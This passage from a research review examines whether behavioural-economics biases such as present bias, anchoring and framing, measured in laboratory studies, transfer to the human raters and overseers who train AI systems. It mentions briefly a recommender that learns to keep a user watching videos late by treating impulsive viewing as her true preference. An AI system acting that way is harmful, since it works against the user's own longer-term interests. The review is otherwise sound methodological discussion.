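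Parameters from other kinds of model have similar problems. A learning rate sets how far a person revises an expectation after each new result. With a rate of 0.1, she closes a tenth of the gap between what she expected and what happened. Maria Eckstein and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, asked 291 people aged 8 to 30 to complete three learning tasks in one session. How noisily participants chose in one task helped predict how noisily they chose in another, though less well than the method would have allowed. Learning rates showed no evidence of generalizing, and some changed with age in opposite directions in different tasks. One reason may be that the best learning rate depends on the task. A person should revise her expectations quickly when conditions change often, and slowly when most surprises are due to chance. A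 rater's learning rate in a laboratory game may thus reflect her adjustment to that game rather than a fixed habit she brings to her work.

### General models of human choice

If parameters depend so much on the task, a model trained on many tasks might learn the dependence. Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), is the most ambitious attempt so far. They further trained an existing language model on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. Centaur reads the instructions and a participant's earlier choices in plain text, then predicts her next choice. It has no explicit λ or γ to carry over from one task to another.

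Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than existing psychological models did. Its predictions also generalized to changed cover stories, changed task structures and some entirely new kinds of task. Judged on predictions alone, Centaur has transferred more broadly than any of the fitted formulas in this section.

Critics doubt that Centaur understands the tasks. Some removed the instructions and found that it could still predict choices well, apparently from patterns in the participant's earlier behaviour. This is a serious problem for a theory of the mind, but less serious for a developer who has long records of each rater's judgments and may not care where the accuracy comes from. A second criticism matters more. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Sabrina Namazova and colleagues had Centaur act as a participant instead of predicting a real one, and found that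 its behaviour diverged systematically from people's. When Centaur predicts a real participant, it can adjust to each choice she makes, but it has no real choices to adjust to when it generates a whole session by itself. Binz and colleagues had run simulations in a few tasks and reported behaviour similar to that of humans, so the result may depend on the task. Until that is clearer, developers should be cautious about using such a model to generate artificial ratings.

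Like the networks trained on gambles, Centaur predicts a person's choices without showing which are errors. A developer could use it to predict how a rater would choose if the same options appeared in another order or with clearer probabilities, and treat any change in the predicted choice as a sign of bias. For this to work, Centaur would have to predict choices accurately in the rater's real task, which differs in several ways from the experiments.

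### From gambles to answers in words

In almost all the tests on risky choice, participants saw a few amounts and probabilities. A rater who compares two answers about a medicine may instead read that side effects are "rare" in one and "uncommon but serious" in the other. She first has to turn these words into something like a probability, a step that no value of γ describes. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) comes a little closer to her situation by describing gambles in words, though its options are still lotteries. It uses BEAST both to create training data and to write instructions for language models that imitate participants.

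The consequences differ as well. A laboratory participant usually chooses for herself and often receives the outcome of one of her choices, whereas the rater chooses for a user she will never meet, and the harm from a bad answer may appear months later or not at all. The rater also weighs accuracy, tone and length as well as any risk, so she may prefer the safer answer for reasons unrelated to risk. None of the transfer tests varied these factors.

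A developer could close part of this gap with a fairly simple experiment. The same raters would choose between gambles and, on another day, between pairs of written recommendations whose outcomes and probabilities the experimenter had set. If γ and ρ from the gambles predicted the second set of choices better than a model with noise alone, that would be evidence of transfer to written advice. The raters would have to complete both tasks twice, because otherwise a failure to predict could reflect only the low reliability of the gambles.

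## Present bias and discount rates

A gamble leaves open what a person will get. Other choices depend on when she will get it, and people often abandon their own plans for something immediate. Economists describe such choices with a discount function, which gives the weight of a reward t periods away relative to the same reward now. The three common ones are

- exponential: γ^t
- hyperbolic: 1/(1 + kt)
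- quasi-hyperbolic: 1 if t = 0, and β_p × γ^t if t is above 0.

Here γ is the discount factor from the Bellman equation, k sets how steeply the hyperbolic curve falls, and β_p is the present-bias parameter, which reduces by the same factor the weight of everything that is not immediate. At β_p = 1 there is no present bias.

Under exponential discounting, each day of waiting lowers a reward's value by the same percentage, so a person never changes her ranking of two rewards just because they get closer. The other two functions allow such reversals. With β_p = 0.7 and γ close to 1, $110 tomorrow is worth about $77 today, so she takes $100 now. When both rewards are a month further away, β_p reduces both values by the same 30%, and she prefers to wait the extra day for $110.

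Some people foresee their preference reversals and others do not. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a person who discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. Joining a gym has a utility of −1, exercising one step later has a utility of −16, and the benefit a step after that has a utility of 30. At the start, she values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. Once she has joined, she values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. A naive person joins and then goes home, while a sophisticated person predicts this and never joins. An observer who assumes that the sophisticated person is rational and patient will conclude that she values the benefit at less than 17, the combined disutility of joining and exercising, when she values it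 at 30.

*Doing it now or later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) shows that foreseeing one's own present bias reduces procrastination over unpleasant tasks but makes people more likely to take an immediate reward too soon. Two people with the same β_p can therefore behave differently, so a developer who borrows a value of β_p also has to assume how well overseers foresee their own bias.

### Inferring temptation from a walk to lunch

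In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) made the first worked attempt to build present bias into preference inference. Their simulated people follow the noisy-choice model but discount a reward d steps away to 1/(1 + kd) of its value. Naive people assume that their future selves will weigh the options as they do now, while sophisticated people know that immediate rewards will tempt their future selves.

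The algorithm considers many possible people. Each has her own tastes, beliefs about which restaurants are open, noise level and value of k, and is naive, sophisticated or free of discounting. It calculates how probable the observed steps would be for each person, then updates by Bayes' rule. Evans and colleagues took the hyperbolic form from psychology but not the strength of the bias. They treated every k within a fixed range as equally likely at first, and the algorithm inferred k together with the person's preferences.

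In their main example, a woman takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there. Another branch of the same shop was closer to her starting point. If she wanted doughnuts, she should have gone to the closer branch, and if she preferred the café, she should have kept walking. She may have been naive about temptation, but she may also have thought the closer branch was shut, preferred the one she passed, or acted at random.

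Adding some numbers shows how the temptation reading constrains her values. Suppose doughnuts are worth 10 to her and, from the start, the closer branch is three steps away, the branch she passes is four and the café is six. If k is 0.5 and she makes no random errors, the café must be worth between 16 and 20 to her. If it were worth less, she would have gone to the closer branch, and if it were worth more, she would have resisted the doughnuts. If k is 2, the range is about 19 to 50. If k is below about 0.17, no value of the café explains her walk. A developer who imports k from a laboratory study therefore determines in advance much of what the algorithm will conclude about the café's value to her.

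Evans and colleagues compared the algorithm's inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 participants who had already seen the character walk to the café on other days rated temptation as the best explanation of the detour. In another, participants without this background wrote their own explanations. They and the algorithm both favoured false beliefs and differences in taste over temptation, which explains the detour only for a narrow range of values. In a third, 50 participants saw a character choose doughnuts twice and the café once, reaching it by a long route that avoided the doughnut shop. The algorithm gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, and 54% of participants thought she did. A model without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts.

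The 54% has a margin of error of seven points, so it is compatible with an even split. Agreement with human guesses is also a weak test of accuracy, because a character in a diagram has no true preference to check those guesses against. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a better standard.

### Estimates for money, work and food

*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) pooled 220 estimates of β_p from 28 articles. In all the experiments, participants divided money or work between an earlier and a later date at various interest rates. The estimates averaged about 0.95 overall, close to 1 for money and between 0.88 and 0.91 for tedious work.

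People may show little present bias over money because they don't necessarily enjoy it when they receive it. A participant who gets $20 today can spend it next week, but she feels the tedium of a task while she does it. Even small delays in payment seem to matter. When experimenters handed over "immediate" money before the end of the session, β_p was about 0.03 to 0.05 lower than when they only guaranteed it by the end of the day.

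*Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021) included other experimental methods and found stronger bias, with an average of 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards, such as food, health and effort. Their 2025 paper, *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, covers 86 studies and estimates β_p at 0.938 for money and 0.750 for other rewards. The estimate for effort falls between those for money and for rewards that people consume.

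Part of the difference for money comes from a correction for selective reporting. In both research teams' data, less precise studies tended to find stronger present bias, which suggests that researchers held back imprecise results pointing the other way. In 2021, Cheung and colleagues' correction raised the average for money from 0.82 to 0.87, with a confidence interval from 0.82 to 0.92. Their 2025 figure of 0.938 lies outside that interval. A person with a β_p of 0.87 would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, while a person with a β_p of 0.938 would wait.

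The correction is less certain for effort, where Imai and colleagues had only 24 estimates from nine studies. Two of their correction methods gave β_p values of 0.90 and 0.93, but a third gave 0.99, which is almost no bias.

These differences affect value learning. Suppose someone is indifferent between 10 units now and a later benefit of unknown size. If we ignore ordinary discounting, the benefit is 10/β_p, which is 14.3 units at β_p = 0.7 and 10.5 at β_p = 0.95. An AI that could secure the benefit for her in exchange for 12 units should therefore do so in the first case but not in the second.

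| Average | β_p | Inferred benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues, all rewards | 0.95 | 10.5 |
| Cheung and colleagues, 2025, money | 0.938 | 10.7 |
| Cheung and colleagues, 2021, money, corrected | 0.87 | 11.5 |
| Cheung and colleagues, 2025, other rewards | 0.75 | 13.3 |
| Cheung and colleagues, 2021, other rewards | 0.66 | 15.2 |

The largest inferred benefit is about one and a half times the smallest. That spread is much narrower than those for loss aversion or probability weighting, though these are averages, and a new group could lie outside their range. In the 2021 data, nearly all the variation between estimates for money reflected real differences rather than sampling error. Of those estimates, 57% showed significant present bias, 36% showed none, and 7% showed the opposite, a preference for waiting.

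Cheung and colleagues found stronger present bias in general adult samples than among students, but weaker bias in online experiments than in laboratories. A developer who recruits ordinary adults to rate answers online would therefore have to adjust a laboratory estimate from students toward stronger bias for the population and toward weaker bias for the online setting.

### Individuals, and what they know about themselves

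A person's β_p for money may be unrelated to her β_p for work. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) measured both in the same experiment and found very little time inconsistency over money and considerably more over effort. Across participants, the correlation between the two values was −0.05. The values for money and food are more closely related. Cheung, Tymula and Wang reported a correlation of 0.60 in a study of 697 low-income high school students in China. The students showed strong present bias for both, and it was stronger for food.

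Experiments with work tasks also provide some of the best evidence on whether people foresee their own present bias. In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (2019), Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin had 100 participants choose, over seven weeks, how many transcription tasks to do at various wages. Participants chose 10–12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate than when it was in the future, which implies a β_p of 0.83. Augenblick and Rabin also had participants predict their own choices, and estimated from these predictions that participants understood only 9–18% of their present bias, expecting to behave as if their β_p were about 0.97 or 0.98.

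A newer online experiment by Cerrone and co-authors (2026) suggests much more self-knowledge. Participants chose 14% fewer tasks and predicted they would choose 10% fewer. The study also shows that assuming equal foresight about money and work, as earlier studies did, can distort the estimates. Reddinger (2025) found far greater present bias for work when the consequence of a choice was certain than when it was not. A developer should therefore expect β_p to change with the design of a task even if the overseers stay the same.

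### Discount rates, and whether the curve is about time

Estimates of ordinary discounting vary far more than estimates of present bias. *Individual Discount Rates* (Matousek, Havranek and Irsova, 2021) collected 927 estimates from 56 studies. The median annual rate was 0.37 and the mean was 0.80. At a rate of 0.80, people would want $180 in a year in place of $100 now. After correction for selective reporting, four estimates of the mean ranged from 0.15 to 0.33.

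Matousek and colleagues suspect that researchers discard negative rates, which look implausible, but keep rates that are too high by just as much. They acknowledge that negative rates could also be missing because many experiments never offer a smaller amount later, and so cannot detect them.

The choice between these averages matters most over long periods. To match $100 now, a benefit in five years would have to be worth about $1,890 at a rate of 0.80, $416 at 0.33 and $201 at 0.15. Participants had higher discount rates for health than for money, and higher rates in laboratories than in the field. *Estimating individual rates of discount* (Percoco and Nijkamp, 2009), an earlier review of 44 studies, found that experimental design had a decisive effect and concluded that pooled discount rates have "a low transfer value".

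The hyperbolic curve may have little to do with time. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) gave people problems about money that required similar calculations but involved no delay, and the same pattern appeared almost unchanged. It was stronger among people who chose inconsistently or felt unsure of their answers, and it grew when the researchers made the problems more complex. As with probability weighting, these results favour treating the curve as an error, at least for money. But a k estimated from one questionnaire may not fit a task with easier or harder sums. The meta-analyses of β_p support time inconsistency in general, but, as Cheung and colleagues point out, they can't show that the quasi-hyperbolic formula describes it better than rival formulas do.

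### Same behaviour, different long-term interests

A small error in an assumed discount factor can mislead reward inference. Skalse and Abate prove that a problem remains even if a developer knows a person's discount function exactly and can observe her behaviour without limit. The problem arises when an AI tries to use the inferred rewards to plan for her more consistently than she plans for herself.

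They consider tasks that end after a limited number of steps, and people who choose noisily according to naive or sophisticated plans. A person's behaviour then reveals how much better one action seems to her than another in each situation, but not how the rewards behind that difference are spread over time. They prove that in almost any such task where her actions affect what happens next, for every reward function there is another that produces exactly the same behaviour but has different best plans under the AI's exponential discounting. This result requires that her discounting over the first step differ from the AI's.

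In the gym example, the naive person's true rewards are −1 for joining, −16 for exercising and +30 afterwards. This report adds a second set, +1, +2 and −6, which would fit her if she liked owning a membership and mildly enjoyed exercise but suffered for it later. With the second set, joining still seems worth 1 to her at the start, because she can go home afterwards, and exercising is still worth 2 − 6/2 = −1 once she has joined. Each choice therefore has the same probability under both sets of rewards, however noisy she is.

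A patient AI that counts all rewards equally would give opposite advice in the two cases. With the first set, joining and exercising totals 13, so the AI should help her exercise. With the second, exercising totals −3, so it should let her join and go home. Ruling out implausibly large rewards would not help, because the numbers in the false set are smaller than the true ones. The developer needs outside knowledge, for example that most people find exercise hard at the time and benefit later. Asking her would supply some of it. Skalse and Abate's theorem concerns only what can be learned from behaviour in the task.

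### Which overseers face a delay

A rater who compares two chatbot answers usually receives the same pay whichever she picks, and no delayed reward depends on her choice. β_p then does not apply to that choice, even if one answer recommends saving and the other spending. She may be impatient on the user's behalf, but estimates from people's choices about their own money, food and work are poor evidence of whether she is.

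Present bias is more likely to affect how carefully she reads. Suppose a thorough check takes effort that she weighs at 10 and brings a later benefit worth 12, perhaps a bonus for accuracy. She checks if β_p = 0.95, because the benefit counts as 11.4, but skips the check if β_p = 0.75, because the benefit counts as only 9. The bias would then appear in the data as noise or as a tendency to favour answers that look good at a glance. A developer could reduce this effect by paying for accuracy sooner. The experiments on tedious work match this situation most closely.

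An overseer who will live with the results of her decisions faces a real delay before some of them arrive. For example, an engineer who supervises a coding agent may approve a quick patch so that she can go home on time, even though she will lose a weekend to it next month. Users whose everyday behaviour trains a system face similar delays. Someone who keeps watching videos past midnight enjoys them now but will be tired tomorrow, and a recommender that treats her viewing as her considered preference will learn to keep her watching late. For these users, estimates from choices about food and other consumption are more relevant than estimates from choices about money.

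A developer could measure present bias directly by asking overseers on Monday how many answers they want to check in full on Thursday, then asking again on Thursday. Asking them on Monday to predict their Thursday choice would also show how much of the bias they foresee. This would give a β_p for the actual work, though the developer would still have to decide whether the overseers' Monday preference or their Thursday preference should guide the AI.

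### A verdict on the four levels

The direction of present bias probably transfers to overseers who weigh immediate effort or pleasure against later outcomes. For choices about money, the average bias is small and may not appear in a new group. Present bias usually doesn't apply to a rater who only picks the better of two texts.

The quasi-hyperbolic form is a reasonable first approximation because it captures preference reversals with one extra parameter. However, the evidence does not show that it is better than other discount curves. A developer who uses it must also make an assumption about how well people foresee their own present bias, and experimental results on this conflict.

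The population average β_p for money, about 0.94, is a usable starting point and has a modest effect on inferred values. For effort, any value from 0.8 to nearly 1 is defensible, so a developer should measure β_p. Published discount rates do not transfer because they depend too heavily on the experiment that produced them.

An individual's value estimated from choices about money does not appear to transfer to choices about work, and a developer using a standard questionnaire about payments would need it to. The correlation of 0.60 between money and food is more promising for modelling consumers, but it means that one measure accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other.

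## Anchoring and framing: effects that replicate with sizes that vary

Loss aversion, probability weighting and present bias each have a parameter in a standard equation. But psychologists usually report anchoring and framing as effect sizes, so a developer has to derive a bias parameter from the data. These two effects have the advantage of high-quality replications, in which dozens of laboratories ran the same materials on thousands of people and published the results whatever they were.

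### Two tasks a reader could run

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) measured anchoring, the pull of a number on a later estimate, by asking participants about 15 quantities, such as the population of Chicago. Participants first said whether the true figure was above or below an anchor, a number that was clearly too low or too high, then gave their own estimate and rated their confidence in it. A researcher could repeat the experiment with the Chicago question by giving a random half of the participants an anchor of 200,000 and the other half an anchor of 5 million, then comparing the two groups' average estimates.

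Framing is the effect of wording on a choice whose outcomes stay the same. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the best-known task, which Tversky and Kahneman devised in 1981. Participants imagine that a disease will probably kill 600 people. Half of them choose between a program that will save 200 people and one with a 1/3 probability of saving all 600 and a 2/3 probability of saving nobody. The other half choose between a program under which 400 people will die and one with a 1/3 probability that nobody will die and a 2/3 probability that all 600 will. The two versions describe the same programs. In the original study, 72% chose the certain program when it was described in terms of lives saved, and 22% when it was described in terms of deaths.

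Prospect theory explains this framing effect by the curvature of its value function. With Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88, and ignoring probability weighting, a 1/3 chance of saving 600 people has 88% of the value of saving 200 for certain. In the version framed as deaths, a 2/3 chance of 600 deaths feels 95% as bad as 400 certain deaths. Neither version mixes gains with losses, so the loss-aversion coefficient λ does not affect the choice. A developer therefore can't use a published λ to predict the size of the effect.

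### What replicated and what did not

*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014), known as Many Labs 1, tested both effects and 11 others on 6,344 people in 36 samples. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello et al., 2018) tested 28 effects on 15,305 people in 125 samples. The table gives some of their results as Cohen's d. Its last column, I², is the share of the variation between samples that sampling error doesn't explain.

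| Effect | Project | Original d | Replicated d | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring, four questions | 1 | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 | 40% to 91% |
| Disease framing | 1 | 1.13 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Sunk cost | 1 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 9% |
| Framing of a discount | 2 | 1.08 | 0.40 | 6% |
| Choosing versus rejecting | 2 | 0.35 | −0.13 | 26% |
| Number in a product's name | 2 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 6% |
| US flag makes people more conservative | 1 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0% |
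| Picture of money makes people defend the social system | 1 | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0% |
| Copying out a story of wrongdoing makes soap more desirable | 2 | 1.02 | 0.00 | 22% |
| Words about heat raise concern about global warming | 2 | 0.31 | −0.03 | 37% |

The last four rows are social priming effects, in which a subtle cue is supposed to change an apparently unrelated attitude. None of the four replicated. FORRT's *Replications & Reversals*, a catalogue of replication attempts, lists another failure, a classic priming study from 1979 that did not replicate in a retest with 7,373 people. The original experiments had 96 participants each.

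The research tradition behind an effect does not determine whether it will replicate, though. The choosing-versus-rejecting experiment, which comes from the heuristics-and-biases tradition, asks participants to award or deny custody of a child to one of two parents. The original participants more often picked the parent with extreme good and bad qualities in both cases, but the replication found a slight tendency the other way. An effect of emotion on attitudes to risk also failed to replicate, as did an anchoring effect in which people estimated the sales of a phone called either P97 or P17. In the classic anchoring and framing tasks, by contrast, participants have to read the number or the wording to answer. A developer should therefore expect more influence from a figure that raters use than from one that merely appears on the screen.

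These projects also do not give a success rate for psychology as a whole. Ten of the 13 effects in Many Labs 1 replicated consistently, but the organisers chose several of them because they had already replicated many times, as Yarkoni (2013) points out in *what we can and can't learn from the many labs replication project*. If anchoring had failed to replicate, most psychologists would have suspected the method. In Many Labs 2, about half of the effects replicated, and the median d fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15.

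### New people and new tasks

In both projects, effect sizes differed far more between effects than between samples tested on the same effect. In Many Labs 2, 11 of the 28 effects varied significantly between samples. These were mostly the large effects, and the variation was usually small. *Heterogeneity in Direct Replications in Psychology* (Olsson-Collentine et al., 2020) examined 68 meta-analyses from projects of this kind and found no significant heterogeneity in 48 of them.

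This is much less heterogeneity than the meta-analyses of loss aversion found, but the comparison is misleading because the laboratories all used identical materials. Their results measure only how the effects vary between groups of people doing the same task. Monin and Oppenheimer (2014) criticise Many Labs 1 for this in *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, and argue that researchers should test several versions of a task to get a realistic estimate of an effect's size. A developer who applies these estimates to people rating chatbot answers is changing the task as well as the people.

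### How strongly an anchor pulls

Many Labs 1 used four anchoring questions, which gives some idea of how much the task matters. A simple model of anchoring is

estimate = (1 − w) × unanchored estimate + w × anchor,

where w is the strength of the pull. If w is the same for low and high anchors, it equals the difference between the two groups' average estimates divided by the difference between the anchors. Jacowitz and Kahneman used the same ratio, with medians, as their anchoring index. Unlike d, w is a bias parameter.

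| Question | Anchors | Average estimates | w | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the US | 100 and 50,000 | 3,200 and 26,700 | 0.47 | 2.42 |
| Height of Mount Everest (feet) | 2,000 and 45,500 | 11,800 and 34,500 | 0.52 | 2.23 |
| Population of Chicago | 200,000 and 5 million | 1.03 million and 3.00 million | 0.41 | 1.79 |
| San Francisco to New York (miles) | 1,500 and 6,000 | 2,850 and 3,990 | 0.25 | 1.17 |

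In the same session, the same participants gave the anchor about twice as much weight (w) when estimating the height of Mount Everest (0.52) as when estimating the distance to New York (0.25). If an overseer reads that a contract is worth $100,000 and then estimates the cost of a software failure at $60,000, her unanchored estimate would have been about $47,000 if w is 0.25 and about $17,000 if w is 0.52.

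The replication also shows how d can mislead. Its d values were higher than the original's, yet its estimates moved less. In the original study, the median estimates of the number of births were 1,000 and 40,000, which gives a w of 0.78, compared with 0.47 in the replication. For Chicago, w fell from 0.93 to 0.41. Part of the drop may arise because the original figures are medians and the replication's are averages. The original d of 0.93 was also calculated differently from the d values in Many Labs 1, using correlations across all 15 questions.

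Many Labs also changed the procedure by telling participants, for example, that the distance was more than 1,500 miles, instead of asking them to judge whether it was above or below the anchor. The hint was true, and a person who knows little about a quantity may be right to use a true hint, so not all of the pull toward the anchor in these data is an error.

Participants' knowledge probably affects how strongly they anchor. Klein and colleagues suggest that samples differed in how much they knew about Mount Everest, Chicago and the distance to New York. American and international samples responded differently on the mountain and the distance, but not significantly so on Chicago, where the results varied most, so familiarity with the United States can't explain that variation by itself. Kakinohana and Pilati (2023), in *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases*, cite earlier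 work that links differences in anchoring between countries to cultural values, but comparisons between countries can't easily separate the effects of such values from those of knowledge.

Psychologists also disagree about why anchors pull estimates. In one account, people start from the anchor and adjust towards a plausible answer, but stop too early. This account predicts that people adjust in only one direction from the anchor, but *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* found no evidence that they do. The formula with w does not depend on this account, but w differs across the four questions, so it is not a constant.

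### The disease problem and other frames

Estimates of the size of the disease-framing effect are more consistent. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, puts it at a d of about 0.60. Rachev and colleagues analysed 88,181 answers from 47 countries, collected in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and found a d of 0.69. As they had predicted, participants who reported more stress showed a larger effect.

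Another analysis of the same survey, with more than 100,000 people in 49 countries, reported an effect of 0.612 on a similar measure, Cohen's h. The two figures are closer than they look. If 65% of one group and 35% of the other choose the certain program, h is 0.61 and d, calculated from log-odds, is 0.68. Rachev and colleagues also found substantial differences between nations. Many Labs 1 found no such differences beyond sampling error, but its samples were mostly American and much smaller.

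A developer can turn these percentages into a bias parameter without using d. An earlier meta-analysis of tasks like the disease problem found that 63% of people chose the certain option when the wording was about gains and 41% when it was about losses, which are log-odds of 0.53 and −0.36. If the two wordings shift the log-odds by the same amount η in opposite directions, η is 0.45, and people without a frame would choose the certain option 52% of the time. The original study's percentages give an η of 1.1. A developer who used that value to correct typical choices would remove more than twice the real bias.

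An η of 0.45 applies only to similar tasks. Kühberger reports framing effects from d = 0.16 to d = 0.91 across variations in design and subject, though the effect never disappeared. One large experiment varied the probabilities, the amounts and what was at stake (human lives, money, animals or crops). The framing effect averaged 26 percentage points and persisted across almost all the variations.

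The wording of the certain option has caused more dispute. David Mandel suggested that the effect depends on an ambiguity, since "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the experiment with precise wording and still found the effect. In a 2001 experiment by James Druckman, the effect disappeared when the certain option stated both that 200 people would be saved and that 400 would die. Kühberger notes that this could be because participants saw both frames or because they saw both numbers. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* favours the first explanation, because its participants still responded to the frame when the descriptions were complete.

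Results for other kinds of framing are weaker. In the discount task from Many Labs 2, participants buying two items could travel to another branch of the shop for a fixed discount on one of them. When the cheaper item was on sale, 49% would go, compared with 32% when the expensive one was. The original figures were 68% and 29%. Stressing the benefits of acting rather than the disadvantages of not acting changes a message's persuasiveness by a d of about 0.10 or less. For food, positive descriptions improved people's attitudes by a d of 0.82 but their intentions by only 0.05. Wording may therefore change a rater's opinion of an answer while hardly affecting what she would do with the advice.

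Kühberger also doubts that framing effects are simply irrational, and sees them as a product of generally adaptive ways of interpreting language. If speakers tend to mention lives saved when a program is good, a listener can reasonably take that wording as a hint that the program is good. The inference is less reasonable when a chatbot uses that wording because raters liked it.

### Published effects and government trials

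The Many Labs projects reported every result, whereas journals often reject studies that find no effect. This publication bias seems to have had little effect on estimates of framing. The average d for all kinds of framing was 0.31 in Kühberger's first meta-analysis, in 1998, and 0.52 in a larger one in 2018 that corrected for publication bias.

Research on nudges, which try to influence choices by changing how options appear, gives reason not to assume the same elsewhere. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) pooled more than 440 effects from over 200 studies and found an average d of 0.43, along with signs of publication bias. *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier et al., 2022) reanalysed the same data and found a corrected average of 0.04, with a 95% credible interval from 0.00 to 0.14.

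Converted from d to log-odds, an effect of 0.43 would turn an even split between two answers into 69 to 31, while an effect of 0.04 would turn it into 52 to 48. A developer who believed the first figure would make a large correction for a bias that might barely exist. But Maier and colleagues also found strong evidence of heterogeneity, so some nudges may work well even if the average effect is close to zero. The evidence was inconclusive for changes to the structure of a choice, such as a new default option.

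In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided much of the problem by obtaining the records of 126 trials, covering 23 million people, from two organisations that test nudges for American government agencies. These trials raised the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for nudges in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small studies made worse, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges. Neither result undermines the framing effect in the disease problem, which replicated in laboratories that had agreed in advance to report their findings. But if the only evidence for a bias comes from ordinary journal articles, a developer should expect a smaller effect than the published average.

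### When the rating scale changes the result

Many overseers score answers on a scale instead of choosing between two. *Under my umbrella* (Fünderich, Beinhauer and Renkewitz, 2025) shows that the limits of such a scale affect the effect size d. On a scale from 0 to 6, scores can spread widely when their average is near the middle but not when it is near the top, and the average can be 6 only if everyone answered 6.

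Suppose a bias raises the average score by two points. If the standard deviation is 1.5 in both groups, d is 1.33. If the same increase puts every score in one group at the top of the scale, that group's standard deviation is 0 and d rises to 1.89. Raters who score mostly good answers may therefore produce a larger d than raters who score mediocre ones, even if an irrelevant feature adds the same number of points in both cases.

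The choice of scale can also distort estimates of heterogeneity. Fünderich and colleagues reanalysed a Many Labs 2 experiment in which participants judged whether a company's vice president had intentionally helped or harmed the environment. Relative to the average effect, the variation between samples was about 1.5 times as large in d as in points on the rating scale. In two other datasets, the choice made almost no difference. The datasets were chosen as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. A developer who has the original scores can avoid it by working with points instead of d.

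### Why a robust effect can measure individuals badly

Many Labs 1 found a significant anchoring effect in every sample for all four questions. That consistency doesn't mean the effect can identify which people are most susceptible. An experiment detects an average effect most easily when everyone reacts alike, which would leave a test of individuals with no differences to measure.

For example, suppose an anchor shifts people's estimates by 10 points on average, and individuals' true shifts have a standard deviation of 2 points. One pair of questions measures each person's shift with a standard error of 6 points. In a sample of 100 people, the average shift has a standard error of about 0.6, so the effect is clear. But the reliability of an individual's score is only 2²/(2² + 6²) = 0.10. With 20 pairs of questions per person, it would rise to 0.69.

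The disease problem is even worse as a test of individuals, because each answer is one of two options. Suppose everybody has a 63% chance of choosing the certain option in one frame and a 41% chance in the other. If each person's two answers are independent, 37% will switch as the theory predicts, 15% will switch the other way, and 48% won't switch. A developer might classify these three groups as susceptible, contrary and immune, even though everybody has the same tendencies.

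Findings conflict on how reliable individual anchoring scores are. Teovanović and colleagues (2015), in *Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, gave 243 students new tests of seven biases. Six of the tests, including the one for anchoring, had a reliability above 0.70. Röseler and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 estimates and reached the opposite conclusion in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring Are Unreliable*. Longer tests could explain part of the difference, as in the example above. The reliability figures from the student sample measure consistency within a test, so they don't show whether a person would get a similar score a month later or with different kinds of anchor.

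If people had a general tendency to be biased, a developer could measure one bias and predict the others. Teovanović and colleagues found little sign of such a tendency, since the correlations between the seven biases they tested were all below 0.20. Most of their tests were reliable enough that measurement error alone doesn't explain the low correlations. Kakinohana and Pilati reached a similar conclusion from a study of 409 Brazilians. As a group, the participants showed anchoring, framing and two other biases, but those who valued independent thought were less affected only by anchoring. This is weaker evidence, because a trait can also fail to predict a bias when the test of that bias is unreliable. Kühberger found no consistent relationship between framing effects and thinking style, and found that skill with numbers had little effect on framing.

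### How much a developer can borrow

The direction of both biases probably transfers when overseers must use the anchor or the frame to reach a judgment. Transfer is much less certain for numbers they merely see, and developers have nothing to correct for in most of the social-priming effects above. The results come from students and volunteers, so they don't show whether professional experience weakens anchoring or whether an AI's suggestion is a stronger anchor than an arbitrary number.

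The mathematical forms are convenient but unproven for overseers. A weighted average with weight w describes anchoring, and a default pull η describes framing, but neither w nor η stays constant across tasks. Prospect theory does not solve this problem for framing. According to Kühberger, it predicts that the framing effect reverses at low probabilities, but a meta-analysis found no such reversal.

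The average effect size transfers well to new people doing the same task. An η of about 0.45 is a reasonable starting point for choices that closely resemble the disease problem. No equivalent figure exists for anchoring, where w ranged from 0.25 to 0.52 over four similar questions, or for the framing of chatbot answers. A developer who controls the presentation can estimate the bias directly by showing random halves of the raters the same options in different words. If the two wordings shift the log-odds by equal amounts in opposite directions, averaging the halves' log-odds removes the bias without a value from earlier studies.

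Developers should not use a rater's score on a short anchoring or framing test to correct her ratings. A longer test might measure her susceptibility to one kind of anchor, but developers would still need to show that her score predicts her errors at work.

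## Judges, doctors and traders compared with lay participants

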